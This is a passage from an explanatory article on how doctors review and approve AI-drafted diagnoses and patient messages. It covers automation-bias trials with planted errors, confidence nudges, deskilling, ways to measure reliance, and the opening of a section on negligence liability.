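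Other companies supervise their chatbots during the conversation. At the telehealth company Alan, a doctor must rate every reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. This catches errors sooner, but a doctor has to be available whenever a patient is. With guardrailed AMIE, the doctor can review cases at any time.

### The test with actors

Vedadi's team wrote 60 scenarios and had actors play the patients. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with AMIE, once with a primary care doctor in the first few years of practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants are US clinicians who diagnose and treat patients, often under some supervision by a doctor. Each human group had 20 clinicians. The clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice and wrote their own notes and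 draft messages.

Another 20 primary care doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient. A further 19 doctors then rated the results.

| Measure | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
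| Conversations without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Warning signs asked about | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first (automated rating) | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewing doctor sent the message, edited or not | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Favourable rating for the whole process, including review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

AMIE did better than both groups on most measures, but this isn't good evidence that it takes a better history than a doctor or nurse. The clinicians had no training in the task, and doctors in particular learn to diagnose while they ask questions. Typing also suits a program better than a person. The distinction between information and advice was also unclear. In one disputed case, AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful.

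AMIE's notes contained false details about as often as the clinicians' notes did. In one case, AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right of the abdomen and then cited the lack of such pain as evidence against gallbladder inflammation. A reviewing doctor could find that error by comparing the note with the transcript. It is harder to notice a question that AMIE didn't ask, and AMIE left out more than a third of the warning signs on the examiners' lists. No clinician would normally ask about all of them, but the reviewing doctor has to notice when an important one is missing and send the patient for a follow-up.

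### What the reviewing doctors changed

The reviewing doctors thought 40 percent of the sections they read, across all three groups, needed a change that mattered clinically. Yet their changes to AMIE's work did not reliably improve it. The independent raters judged AMIE's list of diagnoses better after editing in 7 percent of scenarios and worse in 22 percent. The raters also thought the doctors had failed to edit AMIE's message appropriately in 43 percent of cases.

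This fits the pair-accuracy formula, since AMIE's first diagnosis was usually right and there was little to correct. The early-career doctors were right less often, and the same kind of review improved their diagnoses in 20 percent of scenarios.

The ratings may understate the value of the review, though. Vedadi and colleagues found that the doctors consistently corrected false details. They also often added urgent tests or a more urgent level of care, which a rating of the diagnosis would not capture. The raters may have disagreed with the doctors about who the note was for, since some doctors edited it for other clinicians or for billing. The doctors also had no training in the review. Even so, a hospital should not assume that an experienced doctor's edits will improve a good draft.

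Doctors spent about 40 percent less time reviewing an AMIE case than doctors in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full text consultation. This compares two separate studies, and the saving over a spoken visit could well be smaller because typing is slow. AMIE's long notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes. Seven of the reviewing doctors gave interviews afterwards and described the editing as mentally demanding.

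The study used scripted conversations with known answers and no physical examination. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study and employed the researchers.

### AMIE with real patients

Google has since tried AMIE with real patients, but without the rule against advice. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment, and AMIE suggested diagnoses they could discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit, but not AMIE's treatment plan. The study had no comparison group.

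A separate doctor watched every chat live and could stop it. None had to stop a chat, but on three occasions they clarified or corrected something. In one case, AMIE had put the date of a patient's past operation in the future.

Since one doctor watched the chat and another saw the patient, the study cannot show whether a doctor could safely approve a plan from the written record alone. But it does show how easily doctors in a busy clinic can end up not reading that record. The clinic's doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and in 16 of the 60 they reported that they had no chance to read the transcript or summary. Staff had to email each transcript because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records, so this should happen less often with a better-connected system. If the doctors had been approving AMIE's plans, they would have had to delay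 those 16 decisions or sign without reading.

Eight weeks later, the final diagnosis in the patient's chart was on AMIE's list in 90 percent of cases and was its first choice in 56 percent. These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the final diagnosis was the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list.

Raters who did not know who had written each plan found AMIE's plans and the doctors' plans similarly safe and appropriate, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. This suggests that a doctor approving a plan can add knowledge of what the clinic and the patient can manage. The reviewing doctors in the actor study had little chance to add this knowledge, because their cases did not take place in a real clinic.

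### What doctors do with draft replies

Much of the evidence on approval comes from a simpler task, answering patients' messages. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors at an Indian hospital answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, different doctors wrote an answer from scratch, edited a draft by GPT-4o, or told the model how to change its draft.

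The doctors changed 34 of the 144 drafts when they could edit the text directly, and 51 when they had to give instructions. Other doctors from the same hospital, who did not know how each answer was produced, rated both kinds of assisted answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch. Ratings of potential harm were rare in every group, with 14 for answers written from scratch, 7 for edited drafts and 5 for drafts changed by instruction.

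Direct editing took an average of 28 seconds per answer, compared with 52 seconds for writing from scratch. But when doctors changed a draft, they took 50 seconds, so nearly all the time saved came from the 110 drafts they approved unchanged. Judging from the averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each of those, enough to read 60 words but not to look anything up.

The doctors approved some drafts they did not fully agree with. One draft told patients they could wash their hair a week after surgery. The doctor would have said two weeks but left it because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias. Other researchers have tested for this bias directly, using deliberately wrong advice. The doctors did catch some clear mistakes, such as a draft that told patients to fast for six hours when two were enough.

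The model also sometimes carried out doctors' instructions wrongly. When one doctor asked it to remove the third sentence, it removed the second. A doctor who asks for a correction therefore has to read the draft again before approving it.

These were general questions about a routine operation, so the doctors did not need a patient's record to answer them. Real messages are harder to answer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the trials in working clinics, doctors seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. The drafts did not consistently save time, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that, in a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, the drafts often missed clinical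 context and could add editing work.

Doctors' edits don't show how many errors they missed. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues measured this by giving primary care doctors draft replies that included planted errors. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants did not deal adequately with the errors and warns of significant risks to patients. In the pair-accuracy formula, a two-thirds miss rate would put *w*, the rate at which doctors accept wrong advice, at about 0.67. The rate in a real clinic could be higher or lower, since doctors in a study have no real patient at risk but know that someone is watching.

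### When doctors feel they must check everything

The eye doctors saved time by approving most drafts quickly, but doctors in another study seem to have felt unable to do that. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that writes reports for patients with long-term illnesses on how well they are following their treatment. The doctor sees each section of the draft beside a chart of the data behind it, edits the text and approves it. Three doctors reviewed 24 reports.

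They changed only about 8 percent of the content and found one minor safety concern. On a ten-point scale, where 5 meant as good as their usual handwritten reports, they rated the drafts 4.86 on average. They rated the time and effort saved at 4.79, so on average they felt the drafts saved them no time or effort.

Zhang's team calls this an "accountability paradox", in which a doctor who must answer for the whole report has to check all of it, however accurate the model is. That is plausible, but the study supports it only weakly. The researchers asked the three doctors about time instead of measuring it, and their answers differed, averaging 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38. The doctors may also have checked everything simply because the system was new to them.

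Twenty-four reports without a serious error are too few to show that the checking was unnecessary. If one report in ten contained a serious error, there would still be an 8 percent chance of seeing none in 24. The doctors would need a much longer record before they could safely check less.

Zhang and colleagues propose that doctors check selectively, for instance by focusing on the sections where the model is least confident. Sharma and colleagues suggest that trained nurses or patient counsellors could check routine answers and pass risky or unclear ones to a doctor. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* is stricter, recommending that a clinician review and edit every draft before release.

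### What review costs

A calculation with illustrative numbers can compare these proposals. Suppose a health organisation has 1,000 drafts, of which 70 contain a serious error.

If doctors spend two minutes on every draft, the review takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. If they miss 60 percent of the errors, 42 reach patients. (Biro's doctors missed a slightly higher share.)

Now suppose that software flags a fifth of the drafts as risky and that these 200 contain 80 percent of the errors, or 56. Doctors spend four minutes on each flagged draft and, with more time, miss only 30 percent of these errors. The review takes about 13 hours. About 17 errors get through in the flagged drafts and 14 in the drafts nobody read, for a total of about 31. The doctors work 20 fewer hours and stop 11 more errors.

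This result depends on how well the software flags errors. If it does no better than chance, the flagged fifth contains only a fifth of the errors, or 14. Doctors then miss about 4 of those, and the other 56 errors go straight to patients, so about 60 errors get through instead of 42.

If *q* is the share of errors in the flagged drafts, the number that get through is:

70(1 − *q*) + 70 × 0.3*q* = 70(1 − 0.7*q*)

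Checking only the flagged drafts therefore lets fewer errors reach patients than checking every draft when *q* is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. Below that, it saves the organisation time but lets more errors through.

Doctors could also spend the 20 saved hours on the 800 unflagged drafts, at a minute and a half each. Suppose that at this speed they miss 70 percent of the errors:

| Method | Hours | Errors that reach patients with good flags | Errors that reach patients with useless flags |
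|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes on every draft | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Four minutes on flagged drafts, none on the rest | 13 | 31 | 60 |
| Four minutes on flagged drafts, a minute and a half on the rest | 33 | 27 | 43 |

The last method saves no time, but it stops the most errors when the flags are good and does little harm when they are useless. It also means that a clinician reads all medical advice before it is sent to patients. This method is the safest starting point for an organisation that doesn't yet know how good its flags are.

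To find out, it can have doctors carefully check a random sample of unflagged drafts. A sample of 100 would contain about two serious errors if the flags are good and about seven if they are useless. That sample is too small to measure the flags precisely, but it should usually show whether they are nearly useless.

The purpose of the flags also matters. Zhang's system marks a case as urgent if, for example, a patient with high blood pressure has missed daily readings. This identifies patients who may need attention quickly, but their drafts aren't necessarily more likely to be wrong. Similarly, flagging every draft that changes a dose would identify where an error could do the most harm. The calculation above treats all serious errors alike, so an organisation might reasonably accept a lower *q* if its flags caught the most dangerous ones.

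### What makes approval more than a signature

A doctor needs enough time to read each draft and check anything doubtful. A doctor with an hour and a half for 150 messages has 36 seconds for each, and spending two minutes on each would take five hours. A health organisation that expects drafts to save doctors time should decide in advance which ones a doctor can approve in seconds and which need several minutes, so that the doctor doesn't have to decide under pressure.

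The doctor also needs to see the material behind the draft, which was the patient's conversation for AMIE and the charts for Zhang's reports. If the model in the warfarin case had drafted a message telling the patient to take a higher dose, the message could have read well, so the doctor would have needed to see the dated clotting result on the same screen. If the result were missing, the software should not offer a button to approve the dose.

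The doctor must also be free to refuse the draft and able to arrange better care for the patient instead. AMIE's reviewers could only send the message or request a follow-up. In interviews, they said they wanted to be able to phone the patient, order tests or arrange emergency care. A doctor reviewing the warfarin draft, for example, should be able to order a new blood test and, if it is safe, tell the patient to keep to the present dose until the result arrives. Refusing also has to be practical. If every refusal adds a consultation to the end of a full day, a doctor will be tempted to approve doubtful drafts, even if the hospital's policy allows refusal.

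All of this depends on the workload, because a doctor may review the first 20 drafts carefully and the last 20 hardly at all. The hospital should limit how many drafts each doctor has to approve and provide cover when the queue grows. To test whether the limit is right, it can plant errors in a few drafts, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching patients, and compare how many the doctors catch on quiet and busy days. This is a better test than the approval rate, which is high both when the drafts are good and when nobody is reading them.

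## Keeping doctors from deferring to wrong answers

A doctor can accept wrong advice from a model even with enough time, the right test result on the screen and full authority to refuse it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, aviation researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, and others later found it among doctors using decision software.

### How a doctor comes to accept a wrong answer

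Doctors can defer to a wrong answer because they anchor on the first answer they see. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement of this effect, a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. These figures don't predict error rates in practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions and a hospital probably wouldn't keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

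Readers can mistake a language model's fluent prose for accuracy. An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, tested this with nearly 800 people and an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. Primary care doctors kept their accuracy even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

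According to Xu, experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. If so, doctors working outside their specialty may be more like the students than the experts.

Doctors are probably more likely to defer when they are rushed or tired, or when they believe someone else has checked the answer. A doctor may assume that the developer tested the model, that the hospital approved it for good reasons and that the pharmacist will notice a bad dose. The pharmacist may assume that the doctor has already looked at the clotting result. If both make these assumptions, the answer may go unchecked. Researchers in Lahore, Pakistan, listed all these causes in their trial plans but did not vary any of them to measure its effect.

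### Planted errors in Lahore

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the most direct test of deference to a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors in the test had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

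The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use their usual reference works and choose whether to read GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to see the original recommendations and 22 to see versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them.

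Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group had written them:

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (interval 10.0 to 26.6) |

The averages cover all six cases, including three that were the same for both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap on the altered cases was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the final diagnosis. The scoring helps explain why the gap was so large, because a doctor who accepted a wrong final diagnosis would lose much of the score for that case. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial records, lists 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis and one point each for most other correct items.

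Reading the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the averages suggest. Participants also had more than 12 minutes per case, which is longer than many clinicians get with a patient, so severe time pressure is unlikely to explain the result.

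### Misled by a machine, or just misinformed?

The researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows how wrong information affects doctors, whatever its source. If a respected colleague had given them the same flawed analysis, their scores might have fallen just as far. On that view, "automation bias" is the wrong name for the result, since the effect doesn't depend on the information coming from a machine.

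The objection is a good one, and the comparison group causes a further problem. Doctors in that group had unaltered advice on all six cases, so the 14 points include the effect of losing useful help as well as any effect of the planted errors leading doctors away from answers they would otherwise have reached.

The loss of help could be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the other trial in Pakistan, access to a model raised scores by 27.5 points. Losing a benefit of that size on half the cases would lower the average by about 14 points, even if the wrong advice misled nobody. The trials had different participants, and the doctors in the planted-error trial scored higher overall, so the match with its result may be a coincidence. Still, the calculation shows that doctors in that trial may not have done worse than they would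 have alone.

Two more groups would separate these explanations. One would get no advice. The other would read the same flawed text as the doctors given planted errors, but labelled as a colleague's opinion. If both groups with flawed text scored lower than the group without advice, the wrong information did harm. If the doctors who thought the text came from ChatGPT scored lower than those who thought it came from a colleague, the machine label added to the harm.

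*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared sources of advice using chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice lowered doctors' accuracy whichever label it had, which supports the objection. Other research suggests that wrong advice can be worse than no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

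The choice of remedy depends on whether doctors trust wrong answers because they come from AI or would trust plausible wrong information from any source, though the patient is affected the same way in either case. If the source makes no difference, teaching doctors to distrust AI will not help much, and effort is better spent making the information easier to check.

### A coloured warning beside the advice

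Qazi's team next tried to reduce the deference in a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six vignettes and could read recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. The researchers randomly assigned some doctors to see two extra pieces of information with the advice.

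The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, which appeared at the top of the panel as a reminder that the model makes mistakes. The second was a confidence rating for the recommendation in front of them, with a traffic light. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* explains how the light works. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software takes the average:

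- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange means that it is at or above that accuracy but below 100 percent.
- Green means that all three models are 100 percent confident.

Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (interval 1.4 to 13.9), an encouraging result for an inexpensive change to a screen. The interval is wide, though, and the team enrolled more than the 50 doctors in its registered plan. A published version should explain when and why, because adding participants after looking at early results makes a chance finding more likely. No group saw the accuracy figure or the lights separately, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

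It also leaves open whether the nudge made doctors reject right advice. The 7.6 points are an average over three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice, and very different pairs of effects could produce it. The table uses invented splits to show why this matters. The last column applies each split to a clinic where one recommendation in ten is wrong:

| Effect when advice is wrong | Effect when advice is right | Average in the trial | Average in the clinic |
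|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 points higher | 7.6 points higher | 7.6 points higher | 7.6 points higher |
| 15.2 points higher | No change | 7.6 points higher | 1.5 points higher |
| 25.2 points higher | 10 points lower | 7.6 points higher | 6.5 points lower |

In the last row, the nudge makes doctors so suspicious that they reject good advice. The nudge would still look successful in a trial where half the advice is wrong, but it would make answers in the clinic worse. Before buying such a display, a hospital should ask for separate results for right and wrong advice.

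The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the three models to detect. A researcher wrote them into the advice, so they were not necessarily errors the models would make themselves. Real errors may be ones that all three models tend to make. GPT-5.1 was also rating advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and Feng and colleagues found that a later model in the same series strongly favoured its own answers.

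In the warfarin case, the traffic light might not have helped. All three models would have received the same outdated clotting result, and raising the dose is a reasonable response to that result. They could have been highly confident in the advice, because the mistake was in the information and not in the reasoning.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the system

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors stop trusting a bad system once they see what happens to their patients. It reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors.

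Each doctor saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the doctor rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

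The labels were worthless, since the drug did exactly the same for both groups. In the first experiment it helped everyone equally, and in the second it helped nobody:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
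| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also concluded that a useless drug worked. In the first experiment, the researchers measured the doctors' general attitudes to AI and their trust in this system. Neither detectably affected how often they gave the drug.

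The doctors' decisions helped to hide the error. In the first experiment, they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients. At the average treatment rates, about 65 percent of that group would be expected to recover, compared with 48 percent of the other group, so anyone who looked only at recoveries would have thought the labels were right. To see the mistake, a doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. In the second experiment, the doctors left only about six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they saw few people recover without the drug.

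These doctors deferred to a label, and a language model's written advice might affect them differently. They were anonymous users of a survey website who said they were doctors, and they had no patient histories or test results. Nobody told them whether the system had passed any tests, and Vinas and colleagues think they probably assumed it had. Trusting the labels at first was reasonable. It is more worrying that they didn't change their minds, because patients in a clinic recover or get worse over weeks instead of seconds, and one doctor may see very few of them. Individual doctors probably won't notice the pattern, so someone in the health organisation has to collect and compare the outcomes.

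Doctors may defer less in practice than in simulations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which the researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments. A program did little better than chance at telling notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, which is some evidence against wholesale copying. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

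### Six remedies

The usual proposal is to train doctors. In the Lahore study, doctors still deferred to some wrong answers after 20 hours of training. Both groups had taken the course, so the results don't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Clinical experience seems to offer more protection. Experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better than students in Xu's study, and very experienced radiologists did better than beginners in Dratsch's. A course about language models can't supply that experience, but it can teach doctors which facts to check, such as the date of a test. A hospital should test doctors with planted errors before and after its own course to find out whether it works.

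Having doctors answer before they see the model's view has more direct support. According to Columbia DBMI, Xu's team found that people, including doctors, deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first, especially when it came with a written explanation. Everett and colleagues found that doctors scored slightly higher when the model answered first, but their model alone outscored both groups, so following it was usually a good idea. Having doctors answer first is a way to limit the damage when the model is wrong.

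The only evidence for displaying a model's confidence comes from the Lahore trial. The display's effect on how doctors use correct advice is unknown, so a clinic should test a traffic light on its own cases before relying on it. The colours need to reflect how often the advice is wrong. If the light turns red for half of all good advice, doctors will learn to ignore red, and a green light on wrong advice could make them more likely to follow it.

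Showing doctors the model's reasons or sources has had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those working alone (interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats brought no clear improvement.

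The researchers conclude that reading the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures for wrong diagnoses don't really support this:

| What the radiologist saw | Gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25 to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 63 to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

(The lower figure in each range is for cases where the model's explanation was correct even though its diagnosis was wrong. There were no such cases with step-by-step reasoning.)

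Radiologists who read the model's full reasoning repeated its mistakes about as often as those who saw almost none. Better advice more plausibly explains much of their higher score. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75 percent when it gave a single diagnosis and 65 percent when only the first choice on its ranked list counted. In cases where the formats were all right or all wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. The result for the ranked list is surprising because doctors learn to list alternatives to avoid fixing on one too soon. However, the model was wrong on different cases in different formats, so the comparison is rough.

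Unlike an explanation, a link to a source lets the doctor check the answer against something the model did not write. None of the trials in this section measured whether links reduce deference. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, which suggests that a link to the exact passage, or a test result with its date, should help if the doctor reads it.

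A hospital could also make doctors justify accepting or rejecting the advice. The Lahore trials come close to testing this, because every doctor had to write down the findings for and against each diagnosis. In the first trial, scores still fell by 14 points. No group skipped this task, so we can't tell whether it prevented a larger fall. A doctor can copy reasons from the model as easily as a diagnosis. It would be harder to copy an answer to a question that requires opening the record, such as "What is the date of the latest clotting test?"

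The last remedy is to plant test errors in a doctor's ordinary work and tell the doctor afterwards. Biro and colleagues showed with draft messages that planted errors are a good way to measure deference, but none of these trials tested whether they also make doctors more careful. They might, because a doctor who has seen a hundred good recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one, and a planted error would interrupt the run. Doctors would also be told about the error directly, whereas Vinas's doctors had to work out the mistake from patients' recoveries. A hospital would have to tell its doctors about the programme beforehand and intercept every planted error before it could affect a patient.

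If a clinic can adopt only one habit for high-risk decisions, it should have doctors record their own answers before seeing the model's. This habit has the most direct evidence of reducing deference, and the clinic needs those records to find out whether any of the other remedies work.

### Loss of skill

All of these remedies depend on a doctor who can recognise a wrong answer. If doctors lose practice by letting a tool do the work, they may catch fewer of its mistakes and do worse when it isn't available.

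The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. An AI tool can mark possible growths on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies done without the tool before and after doctors began using it for some of their patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

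This was an observational study, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload, could account for some or all of the fall. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent, since a prospective trial found that doctors neither gained nor lost skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which studied the question in Norway, calls the evidence scarce. Doctors may well lose skill by using these tools, but nobody has yet established that they do.

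The implications for language models are even less clear. A colonoscopy tool points to a place on a screen, and a doctor who relies on it may search the rest of the image less carefully. A language model offers a diagnosis or plan in words, and a doctor who reads it critically might learn from it. At Penda, clinicians' first drafts improved while using AI Consult. But a doctor who asks the model before thinking about the case doesn't get the practice of drafting an answer first.

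A clinic can check whether doctors are losing skill by regularly giving them a few cases without the model and comparing their scores over time. Trainees need this most, because they may never have developed the skill. A hospital could have them work without the model until they reach an agreed standard, then test them again each year.

### Measuring reliance in a clinic

To measure how much its doctors rely on a model, a clinic needs to know, for each case, the doctor's answer before seeing the advice, the model's advice, the doctor's final answer, and the right answer as established later. Without the doctor's initial answer, the clinic can't tell whether the doctor deferred to the model or agreed with it independently. If both give the same wrong dose, the doctor may have copied it or may have made the same mistake alone. Spitzer and colleagues' figures have this limitation because they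 count every match with the model's diagnosis.

Suppose a clinic collects 300 cases, with these invented results:

| Before the doctor saw the advice | Cases | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 190 | The doctor stayed right in all 190 |
| Doctor wrong, model right | 60 | The doctor adopted the right answer in 39 and rejected it in 21 |
| Doctor right, model wrong | 30 | The doctor kept the right answer in 18 and switched to the wrong one in 12 |
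| Both were wrong | 20 | The doctor stayed wrong in all 20 |

The second row shows under-reliance, with doctors rejecting right advice in 21 of 60 cases (35 percent). The third row shows over-reliance, with doctors giving up a right answer for a wrong one in 12 of 30 cases (40 percent). The tool still helped doctors overall, as their right answers rose from 220 to 247.

The clinic needs both rates to judge a remedy. Suppose it adds a warning that cuts harmful switches from 12 to 6 but increases rejections of right advice from 21 to 30. The doctors gain six right answers and lose nine, so the total falls from 247 to 244. Reviewers who counted only over-reliance would consider this a great improvement. Since some mistakes are far more dangerous than others, reviewers should also record how serious each one could have been.

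The right answer should come from a source independent of both the doctor and the model. A later test will settle some questions. For others, two clinicians can review the case without knowing which answer came from the model, and a third can decide when they disagree. The reviewers can spend most of their time on cases where the doctor's first answer differed from the model's, since only those cases can reveal deference. They should also review a random sample of the rest to find mistakes that the doctor and the model both made.

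Doctors sometimes change an answer just because they have looked at the case again. To measure how often this happens, the clinic can have doctors review a random share of cases a second time without any advice. It can then subtract that rate from the model's apparent effect.

The main difficulty is having too few cases. If doctors switch from a right answer to the model's wrong one in 12 of 30 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 25 to 58 percent. A better model makes fewer errors, so the rate is harder to measure. If the model is wrong in 5 percent of cases and the doctor starts out right in 60 percent of those, the clinic needs about 1,000 cases to collect 30 in which the doctor could be misled. Planting errors would produce 30 such cases much faster, but the errors would need to resemble the model's real mistakes.

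Warfarin doses would be a sensible place to start. The software can record the dose the doctor intended, the dose the model recommended and the dose the doctor finally prescribed. A pharmacist can then compare all three with the hospital's protocol, using the latest clotting result available at the time. Some of the planted errors should be recommendations based on an old result, because the doctor in the warfarin case failed to catch that mistake.

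## Who is legally liable when the answer was wrong

A doctor who replaces a correct dose with the model's incorrect one may harm the patient, who may then sue. Courts will mostly decide such claims under rules that long predate language models. The usual claim is negligence in the United States and, with some differences, in Europe.

### What the patient has to prove

A US patient who sues for negligence must prove four things, according to Price, Gerke and Cohen (2024), in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*:

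- The defendant owed the patient a duty of care, as every doctor does to the patients they treat.
- The defendant breached that duty. For a doctor, this means falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done.
- The breach caused the injury.
- The patient suffered damage as a result.

The patient has to show that each of these is more than 50 percent likely.

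A wrong answer does not by itself prove a breach. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that, under English law, a person is liable for failing to make a reasonable choice. A doctor who carefully sets a warfarin dose from a fresh clotting test is not negligent just because the patient bleeds.

Causation can be harder to prove than breach, because some patients bleed even on the right dose. Suppose 10 in 1,000 similar patients would bleed over a given period on the old dose and 30 in 1,000 on the higher one. The increase accounts for 20 of the 30 bleeds, or 67 percent, so the patient passes the 50 percent test. If only 15 in 1,000 bleed on the higher dose, the increase accounts for 5 of the 15, or 33 percent. On those figures alone the claim fails, even if the doctor was careless. In general, the higher dose has to more than double the risk for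 the patient to pass the test. Evidence about the particular patient, such as a very high clotting result on the day of the bleed, could easily outweigh these averages.

### Eight outcomes, two of them with liability

To show how negligence law applies to AI advice, Price, Gerke and Cohen imagine a doctor treating a patient with migraines. The standard treatment is a drug they call Oldrug. Another, Newdrug, may work much better for some patients, but it can have severe side effects, and doctors are discouraged from using it for migraines. Only one of the two drugs is right for this patient. An AI system recommends one, and the doctor either prescribes it or chooses the other.

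| | AI recommends | The advice is | The doctor | The patient | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
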